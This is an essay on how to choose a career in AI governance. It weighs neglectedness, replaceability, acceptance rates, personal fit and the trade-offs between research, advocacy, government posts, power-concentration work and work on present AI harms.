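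The two models suit different jobs. Someone who expects the critical decisions within three years has reason to draft rules or design tests directly. If the decisions are 15 years away, teaching and recruiting look better, because that person's students can do most of the work. The forum member who took comfort in hundreds of future experts was describing the 15-year case.

The opposing side can also grow. The number of people lobbying the US government on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023. If both sides of a contest double their efforts, neither becomes more likely to win, but the next unit of effort is worth half as much. So an advocate who waits for her side to grow may have less influence, even if the balance between the sides hasn't changed.

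Some of the workers who join the field later may be AI systems. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that a problem can look more neglected than it is if others will automate the work as soon as they can, though it also advises watching for windows of opportunity that close sooner. If AI systems can do most policy research in ten years, 120,000 person-years will be a severe underestimate for the 15-year case, and a literature review written now will have little value beyond the time it saves until then. But a law that passes in 2027 will depend on people who know the subject by then, however many workers join later.

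## What one particular person adds

An employer with plenty of applicants will normally fill a vacancy whether or not a particular person applies, so a newcomer adds only the work that would not have been done without her. The formula for neglectedness doesn't account for this, since it treats every newcomer as one extra worker in the field.

Even a small field can have very competitive positions. Pivotal's nine-week AI safety research fellowship in London takes about 25 people at a time. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, put its acceptance rate at around 3%, which implies roughly 800 applications per cohort. That is more than the number of people who work on the governance side of existential risk worldwide, which is only about 500 by the middle estimate, though Pivotal takes technical researchers too. Some jobs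 in a large field attract less competition. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes state government jobs as less competitive than federal ones, even though state policy can influence the national debate.

### Replaceability

Replaceability, the extent to which somebody else would have done the same work, was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours started with. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so her career choice probably saves fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours used this idea mainly to argue for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If the donor hadn't taken a job at a bank, for example, the next person in line would probably have kept the money.

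The charity sometimes went further and suggested that the direct good a person does in a job is typically close to zero, because someone else would otherwise have filled it. It also used this reasoning to partly defend taking harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) withdrew this version of the argument. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for having perhaps discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations, including itself.

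In a 2020 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd divides the good a person really adds by the good they appear to do. If a doctor's operations save 100 lives but only ten of those patients would otherwise have died, the ratio is 10%. The ratio can vary a lot with the labour market. A recruit to a profession that caps its numbers takes somebody else's place, while a recruit to a young organisation that hires everyone good enough as fast as its managers can cope displaces nobody for several years. Todd guessed that supply and demand reduce a person's impact by about half on average, which his interviewer called suspiciously convenient.

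He considers a reduction of that size small compared with the uncertainty about which organisations do the most good, and tells people to think about personal fit first. This advice is sound if the reduction is similar for every job, because halving the value of every option doesn't change their ranking. In AI policy the reduction may vary widely between jobs, because only a minority of posts attract other applicants who care about existential risk.

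### Four quantities

To find what a person adds by taking a job, one compares the world in which she takes it with the world in which she turns it down. The difference is

A − B + C − D

where A is what she would achieve in the job, B is what the next-best applicant would have achieved there, C is what that applicant does instead, and D is what she would do in her own best alternative. Strictly, C and D should allow for further replacements, because the runner-up may take a job from a third person, who takes one from a fourth. Nobody can trace such a chain very far.

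The employer might also have left the post empty. If q is the probability that it would have hired the runner-up, the difference becomes

A − D − q × (B − C).

Replaceability does not affect this expression if q is zero, because she then displaces nobody, or if B equals C, because the runner-up then does equally good work elsewhere. Todd makes the same point when he says that a person either does work nobody else would have done or frees somebody to do other work. Replaceability makes a contested job a poor choice only if the employer would otherwise have found someone nearly as good who now has nothing comparable to do.

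### A think tank or a government post

Suppose Nadia wants to lower existential risk and has two offers. The numbers here are invented and measure only work on that risk.

At a specialist think tank, Nadia would achieve 100 units a year. The runner-up for that job shares her aim and would achieve 90. If Nadia takes the job, the runner-up will settle for a lesser one in the same field and achieve 30. Nadia's other offer is an AI post in a government department, where she would also achieve 100 if she were completely free to work on existential risk. The runner-up for that post is a capable official who would do no existential-risk work there or anywhere else.

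If she would have complete freedom in government, the value of choosing the think tank is 100 − 90 + 30 − 100, or −60, so she should clearly join the government. But if the department leaves her only one day a week for existential risk, the value of her government work falls to 20 units and the think tank is better by 20. The two options are equal at 40 units, or two days a week.

That threshold depends heavily on what happens to the think tank's runner-up.

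| If Nadia takes the think-tank job, the runner-up | Value of the runner-up's other work | Freedom the government post must offer |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the field | 0 | 10%, or half a day a week |
| takes a lesser job in it | 30 | 40%, or two days |
| takes a fairly good job in it | 60 | 70%, or three and a half days |
| takes an equally good job in it | 90 | 100% |

The replaceability argument for government posts is that a runner-up with the same aim would fill the specialist job anyway. As the table shows, this argument is strong only if the runner-up has poor alternatives. It is also weaker if he is much less able than Nadia. If he would achieve 50 units at the think tank instead of 90, and his other option is still worth 30, the threshold rises from 40% to 80%.

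The assumption about the government's runner-up matters too. An enforcement official at the European AI Office has to work on loss of control if her manager assigns it to her, whatever she thinks about extinction risk. If an indifferent runner-up would achieve 20 units by following instructions, Nadia needs three days of freedom a week instead of two.

80,000 Hours warns that people in the US government may find it hard to keep their work focused on AI safety, because most of their colleagues won't be prioritising it. It generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. But it says that politicians rely on staff for expert knowledge, so even fairly junior people can make a large difference. Days per week are therefore only a rough guide to what she would achieve. An official could spend two days a week on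 briefings that nobody reads and achieve nothing, or spend one afternoon on the definition of a dangerous model in a bill and achieve more than 40 units.

The calculation also leaves out the department's other work. If the runner-up would have spent five days a week on rules for AI in hospitals and Nadia spends three, patients lose two days of an official's work each week. Someone who thinks present harms deserve the effort more would subtract that loss and might find it exceeds the gain.

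### How hard the jobs are to get

Most of the published acceptance rates come from training programmes. MATS gave the rates for its research programme in a reply under the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. The table compares them with Pivotal's figures, Kirsten's old estimate of 50 to 100 applicants per government job, and Todd's estimate for ordinary jobs.

| Programme or job | Share of applications that succeed |
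|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| Pivotal, 2026 | about 3% |
| Programmes like Pivotal, according to Häberli and colleagues | 1–5% |
| British government AI jobs, around 2020 | 1–2%, if each advertisement filled one post |
| A typical job, according to Todd | 1–10% |

Acceptance rates for the best-known governance fellowships are scarcer. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 places at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, but doesn't give the number of applicants. Rates are also hard to find for GovAI and for Horizon, which places technology specialists in Washington, as are recent figures for government AI jobs. 80,000 Hours says White House posts are among the hardest to get, but gives no numbers.

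None of the recent rates is unusual by Todd's standard. He suggests that a field short of skilled people might accept 6% of applications where another would accept 2%, so applicants in both would often be rejected. MATS can therefore call unaligned AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems while rejecting more than 90% of applicants.

Applications also outnumber applicants. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 20 of the same 200 jobs. Each job gets an average of 100 applications and 1% of applications succeed, but one person in five finds work. A programme can also lower its own acceptance rate by attracting more applications. Pivotal shortened its main form in 2026 so that most people could finish it in under an hour, and it pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful candidate. Both measures should lower its acceptance rate even if nobody new becomes interested in the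 field.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove that each successful applicant displaces another. IAPS says the size of its cohort will depend on the quality of applicants. A strong applicant there may get a place that wouldn't otherwise have existed, so q in the formula is less than 1.

### How good the runner-up is

The best of 100 applicants does not necessarily have a closer rival than the best of ten, because the gap between the top two depends on how ability varies among applicants. The table assumes that the average applicant would achieve 1 unit a year and that the employer always identifies the best applicant.

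| How applicants' ability varies | Best of 10 | Lead over the runner-up | Best of 100 | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 2 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Exponentially, with few very able people | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| With a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

A large pool of applicants makes the top candidate almost perfectly replaceable if nobody can be much better than average, but a larger pool makes the top candidate harder to replace if ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people are many times better than the rest. Todd thinks ability in this kind of work is heavy-tailed, and that the top candidate in a hiring round could plausibly do twice as much good as the marginal one. He bases this on his impression of hiring rounds and on data such as academic citations, which may exaggerate differences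 in ability.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* applies the same reasoning to a whole field. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. If she fails, her charities lose what she would have donated in that time. In the middle case of the table, the good she adds if she gets a job doesn't depend on how many people apply. With K other applicants, N jobs and an average ability of m, her application raises the expected total by m × N/(K + 1). Her chance of getting a job is N/(K + 1), and dividing the increase by that chance gives a gain of m if she gets one.

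In one of the essay's heavy-tailed cases, success is worth more as the pool of applicants grows, and too many people apply. The field does best with about 11,600 applicants. Beyond that, the benefit of one more doesn't cover the roughly $18,000 of public good lost when an attempt fails. But one more application costs Alice herself only about $690, so people have reason to keep entering until there are more than 178,000 applicants. Both totals rest on made-up salaries and a distribution that nobody has measured, so neither is a forecast. The mismatch between them is more believable, because advisers and employers who encourage applications don't bear the losses from failed ones.

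The essay assumes that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is, but they evidently can't. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's strong endorsement, far more than interviews, credentials or publications. If employers often pick the wrong person, the hire's true lead over the runner-up is smaller than in the table. The essay also leaves out whatever good a displaced applicant does in another role.

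It concludes that people like Alice should keep donating unless they have strong evidence that they are exceptional. It suggests that they apply for a few jobs before resigning, and treat a refusal from a funder of career changes as a warning. Häberli and colleagues tell people with a plausible background that applying is usually worthwhile. The two pieces of advice are reasonably compatible, since spending an hour on a form is a much smaller sacrifice than going six months without a salary.

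Applicant numbers also don't show what the runner-up cares about. One critic commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that by the end of a MATS programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS replied that its participants' technical ability had consistently risen. The critic's figure is only an impression, but if it is roughly right, Nadia shouldn't assume that the think tank's runner-up shares her aim just because he applied to a specialist organisation.

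### Shortages behind the queue

MATS's interviews help explain why organisations reject so many people while complaining that they can't find staff. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations without enough supervisors therefore hire only people who need little supervision, and promising juniors go unhired even when there is money to pay them. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

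In the formula, this lowers C for junior applicants. A junior runner-up for a think-tank job may find nothing else in the field, so by the earlier table, a government post needs to offer Nadia only half a day of freedom a week. A senior runner-up would probably have other good offers, so Nadia has more reason to take the think-tank job herself if she is competing at that level. Junior applicants could find it even harder to get jobs in future. MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to grow another tenfold, according to an episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories with Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS.

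Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on governance are weaker. The main gap in governance was people who combine knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. A mid-career official who knows these things and learns the basics of AI may have few serious competitors, even in a pool of 300.

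Shortages also differ by type of work. In its 2024 study, MATS found that small technical groups mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly, while groups of 10 to 30 people had a greater need for "amplifiers", who manage projects and help other people do research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. None of these people need to be experts on existential risk when they start.

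A manager's contribution includes the work she makes possible. Suppose she can supervise four juniors who would each achieve 60 units with her help and 20 without it. She adds 160 units on top of her own work, provided nobody else could have done the job. But the supply of potential supervisors is less clear than the interviews suggest. MATS expected to accept only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. Either many of those it rejected weren't good enough, or the field is failing to use some of the supervisors it is short of.

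*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that founders have a similar multiplying effect, and that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organisations. Its author has founded an AI safety organisation, declares the conflict of interest, and admits he offers less evidence than he would like. The formula gives the argument some support, because a founder often has no runner-up, so the organisation may not exist without her. But she also takes senior staff from existing groups, and the calculation should include what those groups lose.

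Taking an unpopular job is another way to avoid having a strong runner-up. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* mentions jobs with low pay, little prestige or high turnover, as well as being ready at the right moment, such as already holding a security clearance when a government has to hire in an emergency. Even taking a popular job can make a difference indirectly, if a rejected applicant goes on to fill a post that would have stayed empty.

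### Fit and comparative advantage

Personal fit is how well someone would do in a particular job. The square-root curve implies that an average worker adds 2.4 times as much in existential-risk governance as in mainstream AI policy. Even so, someone three times as effective at mainstream policy work as at existential-risk governance would do about 25% more good in mainstream policy. If returns are logarithmic, she would have to be more than six times as effective at it to do more good there. A gap that large would be unusual, but it is possible for an excellent negotiator who is very bad at research.

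Comparative advantage also depends on who else is available. Todd (2018), in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, argues that it matters when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions. Suppose Nadia would achieve 100 units at the think tank and 60 in government, and her rival, who has the same aim, would achieve 90 and 20. Together they achieve 120 units if Nadia takes the think tank job and her rival joins the government, and 150 if they swap. Nadia's comparative advantage is therefore in government, where she is three times as good as her rival, even though she does her own best work at the think tank, where she is only slightly better than her rival.

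Most US federal posts require citizenship, many are open only to people associated with the right party, and some need a security clearance that can take months to get, but many think tanks employ foreigners. An American who could work in either place and an equally able British colleague will therefore usually achieve more together if the American takes the federal job and leaves the think-tank job to the colleague.

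Such a swap works only if the other person gets the job. Nadia can't be sure of that, because the think tank may leave the post empty or choose somebody with different aims. She can ask the think tank what it would do if she declined, as 80,000 Hours recommended in 2015. She would learn more about her replaceability from a frank answer than from the number of applicants.

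## Arguments about where talented people should work

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd writes that an extra person has the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. People who accept this disagree about which job in AI governance it favours, and some give it little weight. They variously recommend specialist research, government posts, lobbying, problems almost nobody works on, and work on the harm AI already does.

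### Join a specialist organisation

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and people can lower the chance.
2. Only about 1,100 people work on this full-time, by the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.
3. One more person does more good in a field that small than in a larger one.
4. At a specialist organisation, nearly all of her time goes into lowering the risk.

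So a talented person should join a specialist organisation.

Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp object to premise 1 because the probabilities behind it are personal judgements. Someone choosing a career can accept this and still act on her own judgement, as she would have to with any other career, but she can't present the size of the risk as an established fact. The objection to premise 3 is that a small field can face strong opponents or be too small to function. Even if neither is true, a better job elsewhere may outweigh the advantage of joining a small field.

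Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because a full-time job on existential risk can be far removed from any decision that lowers the risk. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, sorts governance work by how many steps separate it from AI companies' incentives. A regulator changes those incentives directly. An advocate is one step away, because they have to persuade the regulator, and someone who drafts a bill is two steps away, because they need an advocate to take it up. A paper that comments on other people's proposals is three steps away, and a general survey of AI's dangers is four. Green-Lowe thinks most research in the field is near the far end of this scale.

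The reply to Green-Lowe is that research that seems remote from policy sometimes turns out to be needed. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (August 2024) says that AI governance work once largely meant researching new ideas, but that people were by then debating concrete proposals, such as limits based on computing power and "safety cases", in which a developer has to argue that a model is safe before releasing it. Some of the early research behind these proposals would presumably have scored badly on Green-Lowe's scale. An applicant can test premise 4 for a particular job by asking who has used the organisation's work and what they did differently as a result.

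### Join a mainstream institution

1. Few people in ministries, regulators and general think tanks consider existential risk.
2. A person who joins one of them because of that risk will go on caring about it.
3. Her job will leave her room to act on it.
4. She is entitled to use that room for this purpose.

So she will do more good there than among people who already share her concern.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people in such jobs lose their original aim (premise 2). If the chance is 10% a year, Nadia, from the earlier example, has about an even chance of still holding hers after seven years, which may be when she first gets real authority. She needed two free days a week for the government post to match the think tank. If there is an even chance that she would stop using those days for existential risk, she would need four.

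She may lose the aim for a good reason, such as learning that the risk is smaller than she thought. She could also choose a post whose formal duties cover loss of control, so that the work gets done even if her beliefs change, though she would then be easier to replace.

How much discretion an official has (premise 3) depends on which stage of policy she works on. 80,000 Hours argues that implementing ideas is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them, and cites American opioid policy as a warning. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally produced fentanyl. An official who drafts the definitions in an AI law can try to keep it from becoming outdated in the same way, and her minister may have no opinion on the wording, which would leave the choice to her.

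The same freedom also lets her do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks government work is more likely to cause accidental harm than most other governance careers, since a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report. She might tie AI safety to one political camp, or help persuade the public that officials have a danger under control when they don't. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could do a lot of harm and to build expertise before taking on influential projects. Following this advice lowers the risk but means she waits longer to have much influence.

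The democratic objection is that she isn't entitled to use her discretion in this way (premise 4). Voters choose a government, ministers set its priorities, and officials carry them out. An official who quietly spends time meant for data protection on preventing extinction has overruled the voters and the ministers, and nobody can vote her out. Müller and Spielkamp describe the fellow in the senator's office as evidence of a direct channel of influence between effective altruist organisations and key policymakers. They also complain that treating AI risk as a neutral technical problem avoids the harder work of winning democratic consent. The objection applies even if she is right about extinction, just as it would apply to an official who secretly used the same discretion to protect AI companies from regulation.

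Governments hire experts partly to hear about dangers that ministers have overlooked, so an expert may brief a minister on loss of control over AI or propose a test for it. But she shouldn't give false reasons for a policy or neglect the work her managers have assigned. A reasonable rule is that she should be willing to tell the minister why she is making a proposal, and should accept a refusal. A legislator's personal adviser has more freedom than a career official, because the legislator can hire her for her known views and dismiss her for acting on them.

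Concealing an interest in catastrophic risk may not even work. Green-Lowe argues that when a think tank does this, politicians who are fooled have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who aren't have no reason to trust it. Segerie, who recommends working with officials from the inside, concedes that this approach has "documented integrity costs". The case for joining a mainstream institution is therefore strongest for someone who is open about her aim, though she may lose some posts and some freedom as a result.

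### Move from research to advocacy

1. Governments and companies could lower the risk a great deal with measures that people already know how to take.
2. They haven't done so mainly because too few decision-makers know about the danger or believe in it.
3. Advocates can change that, and more research mostly can't.
4. The field has too many researchers for its number of advocates.

So researchers should become advocates.

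In support of premise 1, Segerie cites SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found at its competitors would score 59%. Segerie takes this as evidence that companies ignore measures they could adopt. But if combining the best current practices would earn only 59%, they probably leave a lot undone. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, and replies that outside testing and incident reports would at least show when present methods begin to fail.

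He also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the lower figure to about 19%. By that estimate, an agreement would still cut the risk by more than half, but these numbers are one person's guesses about unprecedented events.

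Green-Lowe's meetings in Congress support premise 2. In December 2024, at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. But the policy analyst Dean Ball says that many policymakers have heard of AGI and chosen to dismiss it, partly because they regard it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie answers that if these policymakers distrust the messenger, the field needs advocates who are independent of American AI companies. Such advocates may help with distrust, but not with officials who have considered the argument and found it weak.

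Evidence on whether advocates change minds (premise 3) is mixed. Segerie cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat their message many times and through many people. Such a small effect also means that one extra advocate who sees each official once will achieve very little. In his best example of success, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, but one success doesn't show how often such campaigns fail.

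Green-Lowe's general reason for premise 4 is that a central task should nearly always have more staff than the work that supports it, because a support worker's contribution is multiplied by the number of people she helps. For example, a full-time surveyor is useful on a building site with 1,000 workers but not on one with two. Green-Lowe regards advocacy as central and research as support, so in his view a field with 3.6 researchers per advocate should instead have more advocates than researchers.

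But if research makes each advocate more persuasive, having more research also makes an extra advocate more valuable. A second surveyor adds little because one survey serves the whole site, whether or not surveying is the central job. In an operating theatre, the surgeon has the central task but usually needs an anaesthetist and several nurses.

The right ratio depends on how much each kind of work contributes. Let A be the number of advocates, R the number of researchers, and Y the amount of useful policy they produce together:

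Y = A^a × R^b

A 1% increase in advocates then raises output by about a%, and a 1% increase in researchers raises it by about b%. One more advocate adds a × Y/A, and one more researcher adds b × Y/R. Dividing the first by the second gives

value of one more advocate ÷ value of one more researcher = (a/b) × (R/A).

If a equals b, an extra advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher. If b is three times a, the advocate is worth only 1.2 times as much. For a workforce of fixed size, output is highest when the ratio of researchers to advocates equals b/a, so 3.6 researchers per advocate would be best if b were 3.6 times a. Segerie would like between one and three advocates per researcher, which would be best in this model if a were between one and three times b. Neither Segerie nor Green-Lowe has measured a or b.

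The table shows how many extra researchers one extra advocate is worth.

| Who counts | Researchers per advocate | If b = 3a | If a = b | If a = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's American count | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 11 |
| The same count, with credit for researchers' own advocacy | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 8 |
| The American count plus 64 researchers at three British groups | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14 |

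The middle row applies Green-Lowe's own allowance that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which changes his count to roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates. If research also contributes three times as much as advocacy, an extra researcher is worth slightly more than an extra advocate. The last row adds British researchers whose work American advocates could use.

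The British example shows that research can be reused. Segerie says he uses the same paper, a demonstration that leading AI models could be dangerously misaligned, in all his presentations to policymakers. Advocates in 20 countries could use it too, whereas a meeting in Washington mostly helps advocacy there. This makes the best papers very valuable, but it also means the field needs fewer of them.

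The reuse of research over time matters most if the important decisions are coming soon. Suppose research stays useful for five years and advocates draw on everything from that period. An extra year of research then adds only a fifth as much to this year's output as the model assumes, but it adds the same amount in each of the next four years, so the total is unchanged. If all the critical decisions come within a year, only the first year's fifth counts. With a equal to b, an extra advocate would then be worth 18 extra researchers. The true figure would be lower, because a new advocate needs much of the year to build relationships.

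Advocacy can also backfire, which the model does not account for. If one new advocate in five sets the cause back as far as each of the others advances it, the average advocate does 60% as much good, so 3.6 falls to about 2.2 and 1.2 to about 0.7. Ball fears that hasty action will lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo warns that alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to join the race, as when worries about AI led to the founding of OpenAI.

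Segerie replies to Ngo that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing the European code of practice. He thinks he and Ball disagree because they assign different probabilities to catastrophe. If the probability is about 50%, as Segerie believes, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a flawed law, but someone who puts it at 1% should worry more about the flawed law. Green-Lowe adds that the strict rules his group proposed would have cost the industry about $1 billion a year, by his estimate less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

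Whether a researcher should move into advocacy depends on what she is good at and who will pay her. If she would be only a quarter as effective as a typical advocate, she loses the 3.6-fold advantage. A commenter on Segerie's essay suggested the move for a decent share of researchers below the top tier, provided they meet a minimum standard as advocates. A researcher who moves may also struggle to find a post, as Green-Lowe's staff did when their funding ran out. Segerie admits that known campaigners get less access to international institutions, so moving could also make it harder for her to work inside one later.

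### Choose the problem with the fewest people

1. People are spread very unevenly across the problems that advanced AI may cause.
2. Some of the problems with the fewest people are about as important as the others.
3. They have few people because they are new, and not because the work is hopeless or harmful.

So a person should choose one of them.

The staffing figures support premise 1. The 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, while for many other risks the number is "in the tens". One of those risks is that a small group could use AI to take nearly all political power. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on this risk, and even fewer who do so full-time.

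Another candidate is the moral status of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. In early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people focused on the most important questions, and of little dedicated money (*Understanding the moral status of digital minds*). That figure is probably too low now. The review *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that a group of funders, the Digital Sentience Consortium, has since issued the first large-scale call for proposals on AI consciousness and moral status, including fellowships for people moving into the field full-time. It also mentions a workshop in Berkeley that brought together about 30 of the field's key thinkers.

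If "a few dozen" means 40, one more person enlarges either of these fields by 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for alignment and control. For problems of equal scale and solvability, that person would do 25 times as much good in the smaller field if returns are logarithmic, and five times as much if returns grow with the square root of the field's size. But the headcounts for the two smaller fields leave out people who do related work. Several academic fields study consciousness, and governments, courts and universities employ many people to stop power becoming too concentrated. Some of their work may already apply to AI even if they have never thought about it, such as a constitutional lawyer's work on how to stop an army from obeying one man.

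Neither problem falls clearly within existential-risk work either. A strict definition of existential risk excludes permanent rule by a few people, and mistreating digital minds could be a moral disaster without threatening human survival. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction therefore has less reason to work on these problems than someone concerned about a wider range of bad outcomes.

80,000 Hours is unsure about premise 2. When it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list in June 2025, it said that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, "especially given how neglected" the area is. But its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) also says that the issue may look less pressing once more people study it, or may add little to the total danger if people deal with the other problems on the list. Neglectedness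 already contributes to the ranking, so a reader who treats the high rank as a sign of importance and then gives the area extra weight because few people work on it would count neglectedness twice. The ranking of digital minds is at least as uncertain. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) draws on conversations at a conference on AI consciousness and does not claim high confidence in any particular conclusion.

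The strongest objection is to premise 3, since most people have good reasons to stay out of work on power concentration for now. 80,000 Hours says the field has few jobs and no interventions that it would confidently recommend to large numbers of people. The work could also backfire. Publishing a detailed account of how to seize power might give ambitious people ideas, and warning that rivals are trying to seize power could start a scramble for it. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might stop a company's chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to bear the risk in mind while doing other work, but says that working on the problem directly is probably the best option for anyone well placed to do so.

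One reply is that too few people have worked on the problem for anyone to know how solvable it is, so the first to try will learn something valuable even if they fail. They can also choose projects that would be hard to misuse, such as training AI systems to obey the law or checking whether a model is secretly loyal to its maker. Few people work on digital minds, perhaps partly because the problem is hard, since philosophers have worked on some of its central questions for decades without settling them. 80,000 Hours still thinks people can build a research field and make progress on questions that have had very little attention.

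Work on power concentration may not stay a small field for long. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has said she would love to see ten times as many people usefully working on it by 2027, and expects the first 50 to have a rough time. If the field grew from 40 people to 400, its 25-fold advantage over alignment and control would fall to 2.5-fold, assuming logarithmic returns and no growth in the larger field. A researcher who could start next month therefore has much more reason to rely on the current headcount than a student who needs three more years of training.

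### Work on present harms

Some people recommend this work for the sake of those whom AI harms now:

1. AI already harms people in ways that researchers have documented.
2. Those people have few resources with which to defend themselves.
3. One more worker can reduce the harm and see whether she has done so.
4. The chance of a far larger catastrophe doesn't automatically outweigh it.

So a talented person should work on present harms.

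A critic of premise 2 can point out that mainstream AI policy has perhaps six times as many people as the governance side of existential-risk work. But that total includes lobbyists for AI companies and officials who promote the technology. Far fewer represent people wrongly refused a loan or a benefit, and nobody has counted them.

Premise 3 is one of the argument's strengths. Müller and Spielkamp describe research by AlgorithmWatch on AI models during elections in Germany and Switzerland, which found that safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can correct this fault, and a researcher can repeat the test to check. Someone who tries to prevent extinction may never find out whether she made any difference. But such tests show only that a fault is gone, not how much good the correction did.

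Longtermists reject premise 4 because of the number of future people at stake. Müller and Spielkamp reply that such calculations favour whatever is easy to multiply. On a rights-based view, benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. That is a good reason not to sacrifice anyone's rights for the far future, but it less clearly settles a choice of career, since a person who takes a job in AI safety instead of anti-discrimination law violates nobody's rights. Someone who thinks she has a special duty to the victims of her own country's institutions would have a better reason to choose anti-discrimination law.

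Other people recommend the same work for the sake of existential safety:

1. Preventing a catastrophe will require capable regulators and a public that supports strict rules.
2. Work on present harms helps to create both.

So even someone who cares mainly about extinction has reason to do it.

Müller and Spielkamp hope that present decisions about AI will leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives". A regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software, for example, will have legal powers, technical staff and some experience of companies that hide things. But most of this may not transfer to existential risk. With the invented weights used earlier, if work on present harms lowers existential risk a twentieth as much as dedicated work does, someone who cares only about existential risk would have to be 20 times as good at the work on present harms to prefer it.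 If it lowers the risk 0.3 times as much, she would have to be only a little over three times as good. Someone who also values reducing present harm needs much less of an advantage.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. People therefore had to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could have given them all a high score.

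Messages about jobs did best and were closely associated with those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced.

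The result counts against a mass campaign about extinction, but it has limits. The scores measure which messages people preferred, and nobody had to sign a petition. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can make a whole theme look weak, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research had pointed towards everyday concerns. But they say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail.

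The experiment also doesn't show what people would demand once a campaign had mobilised them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms creates demand for policies that reduce AI's risks in general. But a parent worried about chatbots might ask for an age limit, which would do nothing to stop an AI escaping human control. A commenter on Segerie's essay suggests linking the two concerns more directly, by telling people who worry about racist AI that its makers couldn't reliably control its behaviour even if they wanted to. That is a fair way to win support for tests that would help with both problems. Campaigners who talk about children to pass a law they want for some other reason would face the same democratic objection as the official with an undeclared agenda.

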